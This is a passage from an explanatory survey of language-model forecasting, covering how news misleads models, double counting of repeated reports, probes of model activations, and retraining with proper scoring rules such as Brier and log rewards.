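*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that added context improved forecasts overall, but the prompts also contained market data, which can improve a forecast even without the news.

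### Three ways that news misled the models

Karkar and Chopra describe three kinds of failure, with an example of each. They don't report how often each occurred.

They call the first recency bias, meaning a model gives too much weight to recent headlines. Their example is the earlier question about whether the S&P 500 would stand above 6,050, which resolved to no. The model's forecast rose from 34% to 54% after it read that the index had just returned to 6,000 and that Barclays had raised its year-end target to 6,050.

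The news included the level of the index, which was the fact the model most needed. From 6,000, the simple rule given earlier puts the chance of closing above 6,050 two days later at about 28%, so the forecast should have fallen slightly. But the model had already put the chance at 50% to 65% if the index started at 6,000 or higher. It may therefore have misjudged how much share prices move in two days, an error it would have made however old the headlines were.

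The second failure is overweighting rumours. Karkar and Chopra asked the model whether tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June 2025. They write that headlines about a likely increase changed its answer from no to yes, but the transcript in their appendix shows that the answer was "no" both times and the chance of a yes rose from 12% to 42%.

Some increase was reasonable, because the model's first answer treated a tariff above 150% as a drastic step, while the snippets included reports that the rate had already reached 145%. The tariff didn't pass 150% in time, but it is hard to judge from one outcome whether 42% was too high.

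The clearest failure is the third, which the researchers call definition drift. A question asked whether MATS applications would open in March. Without news, the model took MATS to be an academic programme that usually opens applications around then, and gave a 58% chance. The search returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, and the model took the question to be about that show. It reasoned that registration for a March trade show would open months earlier and lowered its forecast to 35%, but the applications did open in March.

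### When news raises every forecast

Over many questions, news should raise some forecasts and lower others, with little effect on the average unless the earlier forecasts were generally too high or too low. This rule applies even when nobody knows the right forecast for any single question. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 50% chance and is about to read a yes-or-no report that is right 65% of the time. Both answers are equally likely. A yes should raise the forecast to 65% and a no should lower it to 35%, so the two possible forecasts still average 50%.

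Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses the property to test whether models become entrenched in their first answers to questions from Metaculus and Polymarket.

Small models can break the rule badly. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) gave two open-weight models 500 ForecastBench questions, 15% of which resolved yes. The models answered with and without articles from a large news archive, limited to those available before each forecast date.

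| Model | Average forecast | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no news | 33% | 0.159 | 0.707 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with news | 49% | 0.250 | 0.722 |
| Hermes-3-8B, no news | 42% | 0.192 | 0.719 |
| Hermes-3-8B, with news | 48% | 0.226 | 0.750 |
| Base rate | 15% | 0.127 | 0.5 |

Qwen's average forecast was already more than twice the base rate, so accurate evidence should have lowered it, but it rose by 16 points. The news slightly improved both models' ranking of the questions, as measured by AUC, but this gain was far smaller than the loss from the general rise in their forecasts.

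The average forecast also rose from 20% with no articles to 46% with three to five. This comparison is weaker, because events with more coverage may differ from those with little. But the pattern is consistent with a model treating each relevant article as further evidence that the event will happen.

### Two reports from one source

Researchers can measure exactly the error that comes from counting the same evidence twice. Suppose an event has a 50% chance before any reports, and each report is right 65% of the time. A positive report multiplies the odds by 0.65 ÷ 0.35, or 1.857, which raises the probability to 65%.

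If a second report also says yes, the right forecast depends on where it came from:

- If the reports are independent, the odds are 1.857 × 1.857, or 3.449, and the probability is 77.5%.
- If both reports repeat one source's reading exactly, the second adds nothing and the probability stays at 65%.

A forecaster who treats the repeated report as independent will therefore give a probability 12.5 percentage points too high. Reports that share a source but can each misstate what it said fall between these two cases. If errors in the two reports have a correlation of 0.3, the second counts as about half an independent report, and the right forecast is 72%.

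In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) built 2,976 problems of this kind and gave them to six models, mostly in late October 2026. Each problem has two sources, with three reports from each. The prompt gives the starting probability, the reliability of the reports, which reports share a source and how strongly they depend on each other. This is everything needed to calculate the exact answer, and the models don't search for information.

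The researchers estimated how much weight each model gave to three agreeing reports from one source, measured in independent reports. The right weight is 1 when the three repeat a single reading. The last column below shows the forecast that each average weight implies for one such source, given a starting probability of 50%. The models did not give these forecasts themselves.

| | Weight of three repeated reports | Implied forecast |
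|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | 1.00 | 65% |
| Treating all three as independent | 3.00 | 86% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.00 | 65% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.00 | 65% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.91 | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3.38 | 89% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.51 | 97% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.12 | 52% |

At every level of dependence, Opus and Sol were within a tenth of a percentage point of the exact answer on all but one or two of the 2,976 problems. Haiku counted the repeated reports almost as if they were independent, and the two open-weight models gave them even more weight. Luna mostly ignored the reports, and more than half of its answers repeated the starting probability.

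Haiku and Luna erred in opposite directions, one overreacting to the evidence and the other barely reacting, but their scores were similar. With fully repeated reports, Haiku's expected Brier score was 0.031 worse than the exact answer's and Luna's was 0.029 worse. A reader could not detect the difference in how they used the evidence from these scores alone.

Opus and Sol reasoned before answering, while Haiku and Luna ran with reasoning switched off, so the results don't show how well the smaller models could do with reasoning.

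Telling a model to count each source only once reduced Haiku's loss from 0.031 to 0.001 when the reports were fully repeated. But when the reports from one source had independent errors, the same instruction increased Opus's and Sol's loss by 0.044, because they followed it and ignored four of the six useful reports.

Real news doesn't come with a stated reliability. In another test, Shao and colleagues withheld the exact strength of the dependence and described it only as low, moderate, high or very high. Opus then matched the exact answer on 319 of 998 problems and Sol on 435, although both had matched it on all 998 when given the full information. Some of these misses were unavoidable because the exact answer depends on numbers the models no longer had. The near-perfect scores therefore show that the models could do the calculation, but don't establish that they can judge how far two newspaper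 articles overlap.

Overlap of this kind is common. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, found that at least 19% of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 were near-copies of an article from another outlet. Many were news-agency stories or came from newspapers with the same owner.

They also tested how models respond to copies, using false claims about invented people so that the models could not rely on memory. The models judged each claim true or false, without giving a probability. These are the shares of false claims that they accepted:

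| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies, with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

Three copies contain no more evidence than one report, so the first two columns should match. The two smaller models accepted far more claims after reading three copies than after reading one report, and the note had no clear effect on either model. Llama accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from the same outlet, which suggests it responded to the number of different outlet names.

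The note did affect Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers, but it made the model reject claims that it would often have accepted after a single report. Its 0% is partly due to the fact that it could only answer "true" or "false". When it could also answer "unsure", it did so for every claim that came with the note.

Researchers can study how models weigh evidence on real questions too. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) records the evidence that one system gathered and replays it in the same order to several methods of updating forecasts, so differences in their scores can't come from better search. According to the paper, multiplying the evidence together as if it were independent counts the overlapping parts more than once.

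### Removing a source

An article can affect a forecast without appearing in the model's explanation. Sarfati and colleagues tested this on 354 questions by removing the news articles from each prompt one at a time. They compared the average of three replies to each shortened prompt with the average of three replies to the original.

Removing an article changed the stated probability by more than five points in 460 of 1,303 cases. In 107 of those 460 (23%), the written reasoning changed no more than it normally does between two replies to the same prompt, so a reader who relied on the reasoning would have missed the article's influence.

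The 23% is a rough estimate. Averages of three replies can differ by five points by chance, so some of the 107 articles may have had no influence. The researchers also measured changes in the reasoning by comparing words and character sequences, which can miss a small change in wording that matters to the argument.

The model's reasoning more openly disclosed the influence of evidence that the researchers added. They inserted one misleading article, written by Claude Sonnet 4, into the prompt for each of 489 questions. On 81% of the questions, the model adopted the false evidence and mentioned it in its reasoning. On 2.5%, it adopted the evidence without mentioning it, and on 15%, it mentioned the evidence but did not adopt it. The model gave a lot of weight to almost any plausible article.

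### Stating the wrong number

If a model has weighed the evidence well but states a poor probability, its activations, the numbers inside the model as it processes text, may contain a better estimate. Sarfati and colleagues looked for one with probes, which are small programs that read these activations. They trained the probes on past questions to estimate whether the model's answer would be correct, and left the model itself unchanged.

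The models tested were Eternis-Forecaster 8B and two general-purpose open-weight models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air. The AUC here measures how well the estimates separate correct answers from wrong ones.

| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUC, stated | AUC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.758 | 0.756 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.669 | 0.768 |
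| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.691 | 0.783 |

The probes were much better calibrated than the stated probabilities in all three cases. When Eternis-Forecaster stated a probability of about 93%, for example, its answer was right only 70% of the time. But the comparison favours the probes, because they had learned from thousands of known outcomes while the stated probabilities were uncorrected. Recalibrating the stated probabilities on the same outcomes might have closed much of the gap.

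Recalibration that preserves the order of forecasts can't raise AUC, so the last two columns are better evidence of hidden information. Eternis-Forecaster's probe had no advantage in those columns. GLM-4.5-Air's probe did, and it still led by 0.110 (95% interval 0.069 to 0.149) on replies in which the model had not written a probability partway through its reasoning. A similar check reduced the lead of GLM-4.7-Flash's probe to 0.055, with an interval that just includes zero.

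GLM-4.5-Air's activations therefore contained information about its likely errors that its stated probabilities didn't reflect. A probe can combine clues that the model never combined, so this doesn't prove that the model had reached a better estimate and failed to report it.

When the researchers removed or added an article, the probe's estimate and Eternis-Forecaster's stated probability also moved in the same direction in 84% of 1,792 cases. In the 107 cases where the reasoning had not changed, they did so 79% of the time. Both measures come from the same model, so their agreement doesn't show that the forecast moved in the right direction.

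A simpler way to study the probability a model states is to keep the evidence the same and change how the model is asked for it. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, the share of answers at the extreme ends of the scale fell by 7 to 39 percentage points. The wording of a request can evidently change the number a model gives, though this test can't show which number was better.

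### Forecasts made before the reasoning

Much of a forecast may be settled before a model writes any reasoning. Sarfati and colleagues tested this on a larger model from the same family, Eternis-Forecaster 32B, by giving it an empty reasoning section and making it answer at once. On 67% of the main test questions, this immediate answer matched the one it gave most often after reasoning. Reasoning barely changed its confidence and raised its accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points.

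The model had read the articles before it answered, so an early forecast doesn't mean that it ignored them. The articles may influence the forecast while the model reads the prompt, which would explain how an article can have an effect without appearing in the reasoning.

Reasoning didn't make up for missing evidence either. Of the third of questions where the model's immediate answers were most divided, the articles mentioned the correct answer for only 5%. Accuracy on these questions was 9% without reasoning and 13% with it.

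These findings may not hold for larger models. Systems such as the AIA Forecaster search while they reason, so a forecast made at the start can't take into account the evidence they find later. Reasoning also matters more when a question requires calculation. When Shao and colleagues told Claude Haiku 5.5 not to show its working, its replies became much shorter and the number of exact answers fell from 375 to 75 out of 998.

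Outside researchers can't train probes on closed models such as Claude Opus 5.5 because they have no access to the activations. They can still compare a model's forecasts with and without one article in the prompt, sampling enough replies to separate the article's effect from chance.

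## Open-weight models, and what training on past questions changes

Developers can retrain open-weight models on forecasting questions whose outcomes are already known. Several teams have done so since 2025, and some report that their models forecast about as well as much larger closed ones. How impressive that is depends partly on how far behind open-weight models were before the extra training.

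### Open and closed models under the same conditions

In spring 2026 Metaculus ranked 65 of its own bots on 327 live questions. The bots shared a basic prompt, and the top twelve used the same news service, so they differed mainly in the model and how long it reasoned. Each bot's score depends on how much probability it gave the actual outcomes relative to the other bots, so an average bot scores about zero.

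GPT-5.1 came first with 11.32 (95% interval 7.18 to 15.45). The best open-weight model, DeepSeek 3.2, came fifth with 7.22 (3.84 to 10.60), and the older DeepSeek V3.1 came twelfth with 5.89.

Because the intervals overlap, the ranking doesn't establish that GPT-5.1 forecasts better than DeepSeek 3.2, or that the two are equally good. If the errors in the two averages are independent, the interval for the 4.1-point gap runs from about −1 to 9. GPT-5.1 also finished first among 65 bots, and winners of large contests have usually had some luck.

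DeepSeek 3.2 finished between two versions of GPT-5.2, which scored 8.62 with high reasoning effort and 6.47 without it. These gaps are also small enough to be due to chance.

The gap between open-weight and closed models looks wider on *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI*, a continuous leaderboard that Metaculus also runs, with a fixed prompt. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had 19.54 and GPT-5.1 had 16.07. The highest-scoring open-weight model, Kimi K2, had 12.53, about level with the older Claude Opus 4.1 at 12.28.

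*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also found a clear gap when it tested 12 models on 230 past Polymarket events from March to May 2026. All the models had the same search tools and news archive. The five closed models all had better Brier scores than every open-weight model. The best closed model scored 0.546 and the best open-weight model, GLM-5, scored 0.625, while market prices scored 0.498. Most events had more than two possible outcomes, so these scores use the 0-to-2 scale and aren't comparable with the yes-or-no scores elsewhere.

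Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, ran other models on the same events and on 343 questions from another benchmark, FutureX:

| Model | Brier score, Forecast-Dojo | Brier score, FutureX |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 0.624 | 0.497 |
| Qwen3.5-397B (open) | 0.653 | 0.556 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low effort | 0.656 | 0.564 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open) | 0.663 | 0.514 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 (open) | 0.719 | 0.555 |
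| GLM-4.5-Air (open) | 0.731 | 0.612 |
| Equal chance for every outcome | 0.771 | 0.680 |

The 95% intervals extend about 0.05 either side of each model's score. Claude had the best score on both sets at high effort, but at low effort it was no better than Qwen3.5. Comparing "open" with "closed" models would hide this result.

Comparing open-weight models from 2024 with closed models from 2025 exaggerates the difference in forecasting skill between open and closed models. Li and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-32B only matched the base rate while four Claude models beat it, but the Qwen model was about a year older and its training data ended in October 2023. Its weaker forecasts may reflect its age, its size or its outdated knowledge. Among the 2026 models that Wang and colleagues tested without search, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored only a few percentage points lower in skill than GPT-6 Astra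 and Claude Opus 5.5.

### How a model learns from known outcomes

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, describe the usual training method. They work at Lightning Rod Labs, a company that develops forecasting models, and they retrained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions generated from news. The training works as follows:

1. The model receives a yes-or-no question and news published before a certain date.
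2. It writes four separate answers, each with its own reasoning and probability.
3. A different model, which can read later news, determines what happened.
4. A scoring rule turns each of the four probabilities into a reward.
5. The training program makes answers with above-average rewards more likely in future and the others less likely.

Suppose the four probabilities are 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and the reward is the negative Brier score. If the event happens, the rewards are −0.64, −0.36, −0.16 and −0.04, with an average of −0.30. The program reinforces the 80% answer most, because its reward is 0.26 above average, and makes the 20% answer less likely, because its reward is 0.34 below average.

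That would be the wrong lesson if the event had only a 20% chance and happened by luck. But among many such events, four out of five don't happen, and when they don't, the 20% answer scores 0.26 above average. Its average advantage over all the events is therefore 0.2 × (−0.34) + 0.8 × 0.26, or +0.14, while the 80% answer's is −0.22. This is how the model can learn suitable probabilities even though each question resolves only to yes or no.

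The events need to come after the model's training cutoff. Otherwise the program might reward the model for remembering outcomes instead of forecasting them.

### Why the reward favours honest probabilities

The Brier reward is highest on average when the model gives the true probability, as shown earlier. The log reward has the same property. It is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, so if an event has a true probability q and the model gives p, the expected reward is

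q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

The slope of the expected reward with respect to p is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p). This is positive when p is below q, zero when p equals q and negative when p is above q, so the expected reward peaks at the honest answer, p = q.

For an event with a 70% chance, the expected rewards are:

| Forecast | Expected Brier reward | Expected log reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.25 | −0.693 |
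| 70% | −0.21 | −0.611 |
| 90% | −0.25 | −0.765 |

If an event happens 70% of the time, the Brier rule penalizes the error in forecasts of 50% and 90% equally, because both are off by 20 points. The log rule penalizes the error in the 90% forecast almost twice as much, because that forecast leaves only 10% for an outcome that happens 30% of the time.

The Brier and log rules differ most for forecasts near 0 and 1. If a model gives an event a 1% chance and it happens, the Brier reward is −0.980 and the log reward is −4.6. With a forecast of 0.1%, the Brier reward is only slightly lower, at −0.998, but the log reward falls to −6.9. A forecast of zero would earn a log reward of minus infinity, so developers usually keep probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%.

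Training with the Brier rule therefore only weakly penalizes a model for confusing a 2% chance with a 0.1% chance. Giving 0.1% to an event with a 2% chance raises the average penalty by only 0.0004, about a hundredth of the increase from giving 50% to an event with a 70% chance. Under the log rule, the first error raises the average penalty by 0.041, half as much as the second.

The log rule's large penalties can also make training less stable. The forecasting company Mantic found that the Brier rule gave steadier results than the log rule (*Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, Thinking Machines, 2026). Mantic suggests this is because Brier rewards can't fall below −1, so a single badly wrong forecast has less influence.

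### How a proper scoring rule can go wrong

A common training method, GRPO, divides the rewards for each question by their standard deviation, which removes the incentive to forecast honestly. Suppose an event has a 10% chance and the model's answers are spread evenly over 5%, 10% and 15%. Their Brier rewards differ about nine times as much when the event happens as when it doesn't. These larger differences are needed to make up for how rarely the event happens, but dividing by the standard deviation makes the two cases equally influential. Training would then initially push the model towards about 1% instead of 10%, according to a formula that Ye and colleagues derive in the AlphaBet paper.

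They tested this by training GLM-4.5-Air with and without the division. The division worsened both the Brier and log scores but barely changed how often the top choice was correct. Most of the damage was to the reliability term, because the forecasts became too extreme. Lightning Rod Labs and Mantic both leave the division out.

Training is also harder on questions without a fixed list of answers, because a Brier reward gives a model little incentive to guess when it is unsure. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, trained models to answer questions such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister, and to state the probability q that the answer was right. Their version of the Brier reward is 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. A model whose best guess has a 10% chance of being right gets an average reward of only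 0.01 for stating 10%, compared with zero for answering "Unknown" with a probability of zero.

The model had little to gain from guessing, and it answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Chandak and colleagues then added one point for each right answer, which raised the expected reward for the same guess to 0.11. The best probability to state stays the same, because the extra point doesn't depend on the stated probability. "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%, and accuracy and the Brier score improved. Rewarding accuracy alone had made calibration so bad that always stating a probability of zero would have scored better.

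### Five scoring rules compared

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, August 2026) compared five scoring rules as training rewards. Three of the researchers work at Lightning Rod Labs, and the other two are academics, including Philip Tetlock, known for his research on superforecasters. The team trained OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b on 7,076 past questions and tested it on 965 others, supplying summaries of earlier news with every question.

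The questions came from news between July 2024 and January 2026, and 28.5% of the test questions resolved yes. Always forecasting that base rate gives a Brier score of 0.204 (0.285 × 0.715), which is the baseline for the skill scores below. Log scores are negative, and scores closer to zero are better.

| Reward used in training | Brier score | Skill score | Log score | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
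| None (original model) | 0.1861 | 9% | −0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 19% | −0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Log | 0.1653 | 19% | −0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 18% | −0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 18% | −0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 15% | −0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
| Base rate | 0.204 | 0% | −0.598 | 0 | 0.5 |

All five rules favour honest probabilities but weight mistakes differently. Beta(2,8) is most sensitive to errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) to errors near 50%. The spherical rule behaves much like the Brier rule.

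Training roughly doubled the model's skill score. The Brier-trained version improved on the original by 0.021 (95% interval 0.012 to 0.031), so the gain is unlikely to be due to luck in the choice of test questions. Training with Beta(8,8) helped least, perhaps because it gives little weight to errors far from 50%, where many of the forecasts on these questions should be.

The data can't show whether Brier or log is the better reward. The Brier-trained version led by only 0.0005, and when Turtel and colleagues repeated the training three times with each rule, the log-trained versions had the slightly better average score (0.1651 against 0.1662). The log rule's advantage in calibration remained in the repeated runs, with an average ECE of 0.043 against 0.066.

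### Better judgement or better numbers

Most of the improvement in that experiment seems to come from better calibration. Across the repeated runs, the ECE fell by about 60% with the log rule and 40% with the Brier rule. The AUC, which measures how well the model separates events that happened from those that didn't, averaged 0.740 with either rule, only 0.015 higher than for the original model.

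In another analysis that supports the same conclusion, Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model to divide the improvement into less bias (probabilities that are generally too high or too low), less noise (random variation between forecasts) and more information about the outcomes. Less bias accounted for the largest part of the gain with both the Brier and log rules. More information accounted for a little over a third of the gain with the Brier rule and about an eighth with the log rule.

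The trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the original did, which helped because few of the questions resolved yes. But the yes rate was almost the same in training (27%) as in the test, so the test couldn't show whether the models had learned to judge each question better or only that such questions usually resolve no. A model that had learned only the latter would give probabilities that are too low on questions where yes is common, as the recalibrated forecasts did when Dai and colleagues moved them to Kalshi.

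Platt scaling, fitted to the same 7,076 training questions, might have achieved much of this without retraining. Turtel and colleagues don't make that comparison, so the benefit of retraining over simple recalibration is unknown.

Repeated sampling is another alternative that needs little compute. Taking the median of five answers from the original model raised its AUC to 0.742, about the same as the log-trained model's with single answers, but its ECE barely changed, at 0.107. Training and sampling also worked well together. The median of five answers from the Brier-trained model had an AUC of 0.771 and a Brier score of 0.161.

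AlphaBet gives stronger evidence that training can improve judgement. Ye and colleagues let GLM-4.5-Air search for its own news during training and had it forecast each of 1,028 past events on several dates. On the later Forecast-Dojo events, the model's Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626, almost the same as Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high effort. It also picked the right outcome 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6%. Adjusting the probabilities without changing their order can't raise this accuracy, because the model's first choice stays the same.

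The researchers then separated finding evidence from using it. They saved the articles that the original and the trained model had found, and gave each set to both models without search tools:

| Model making the forecast | Articles found by the original | Articles found by the trained model | No articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GLM-4.5-Air | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
| Trained GLM-4.5-Air | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |

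With the same articles, the trained model scored about 0.06 better. Its choice of articles improved the score by only about 0.015, although GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also forecast slightly better with the articles it chose. More than half of the 0.06 remained when neither model had any articles, so much of the gain didn't come from reading the evidence better. The trained model may have learned better default probabilities, or picked up some recent facts from the news it read during training.

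### Retrained models on live questions

Lightning Rod Labs avoided leaked outcomes by running a live test of Foresight-32B, another retrained version of Qwen3-32B. On 25 July 2025 it collected forecasts on 251 Polymarket questions that were due to resolve within a month, excluding any priced below 5% or above 95%. None of the models saw the market prices. Lightning Rod Labs' *Foresight-32B* gives these results:

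| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | 0.170 | |
| Foresight-32B | 0.199 | 0.060 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.205 | 0.078 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.213 | 0.082 |
| Grok-4 | 0.218 | 0.091 |
| Claude Opus | 0.221 | 0.089 |
| Qwen3-32B, before training | 0.253 | 0.192 |

The improvement over the original Qwen model is large and closes about 65% of the gap between that model's score and the market price's. The lead of 0.006 over o3 is far too small to establish with 251 questions. The company doesn't give the yes rate, but a score of 0.199 beats always forecasting the base rate only if between about 27% and 73% of the questions resolved yes.

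It is also unclear how much training data this took. The company's announcement, *Foresight-32B Beats Frontier LLMs on Live Polymarket Predictions* (2025), mentions fewer than 10,000 training examples, while the model's documentation mentions about 10,000 real questions and 100,000 synthetic ones. Both put the synthetic share at nearly 70%, but the documentation's counts imply about 91%.

Lightning Rod Labs has since released newer versions. Its *How We Built the Number 1 AI Forecaster* reports that Foresight V3 reached first place on Prophet Arena, ahead of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. This is useful evidence because University of Chicago researchers run the benchmark, use live questions and give every model the same information.

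Training doesn't always help on live questions. *Scaffolding vs Reinforcement Finetuning for AI Forecasting* describes a bot that entered a small Metaculus tournament in autumn 2025 using a retrained version of OpenAI's closed o4-mini. The retrained bot scored −0.7 on yes-or-no questions (higher is better), while a simpler bot without the training scored 2.4. The retrained bot beat the simpler one on numerical questions, 14.6 to 9.3, but the sample was small.

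### Retrained models on past questions

The other developers' results come from past questions, where leaked outcomes can inflate scores. Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions and tested it on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus's bot tournament for the second quarter of 2025. On a log scale where 50% forecasts score 0 and perfect ones score 100, training raised its score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro. Always forecasting 18.8%, the yes rate in the previous tournament, would have scored 22.3.

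Converted to probabilities, these scores mean that the constant forecast, a simple base rate, gave what actually happened an average probability (geometric mean) of 58.4%, compared with 65.3% for the original model and 68.7% for the retrained model. Both models clearly beat the base rate, and the training added about three percentage points.

Much of this depended on Mantic's research system, which gathered evidence for each question beforehand. Without that research and the system's forecasting tools, training added 3 points instead of 7, and the retrained model still did worse than the original model did with both.

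Mantic's training questions ran until December 2025, months after the test questions closed. Articles supplied with the later training questions could therefore have mentioned the outcomes of test questions. Mantic doesn't report whether this happened, but training only on questions that closed before the test began would have prevented it.

Chandak and colleagues avoided this overlap when they retrained Qwen3-8B to make OpenForecaster 8B. They trained it on about 52,000 open-ended questions from news up to April 2025 and 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, then tested it on 302 open-ended questions from May to August. It had a better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b, a model about 15 times its size, though several larger models answered more questions correctly. But on 449 yes-or-no Metaculus questions from May to November 2025, gpt-oss-120b still did much better.

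Training a model on one kind of question may not improve its forecasts on another. In a smaller trial, training Qwen3-8B on 20,000 open-ended questions raised its accuracy on such questions from 19.3% to 22.4%, and its score on the adapted Brier scale (higher is better) from −0.009 to 0.086. Training on those questions alone didn't improve its yes-or-no forecasts. Training only on yes-or-no questions improved those forecasts but raised the open-ended score only to 0.004.

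An outside test of the same training recipe had mixed results. Ye and colleagues, who were comparing the recipe with their own method, applied it to GLM-4.5-Air. The Brier score improved from 0.612 to 0.583 on FutureX but worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 on Forecast-Dojo. They suggest that the recipe suits a model that is given its articles. When the retrained model had to find its own, it made 8.3 searches and other tool calls per forecast, down from 12.4 before training. The result shows that a model can become better at using the evidence in its prompt and still forecast worse if it gathers less evidence.
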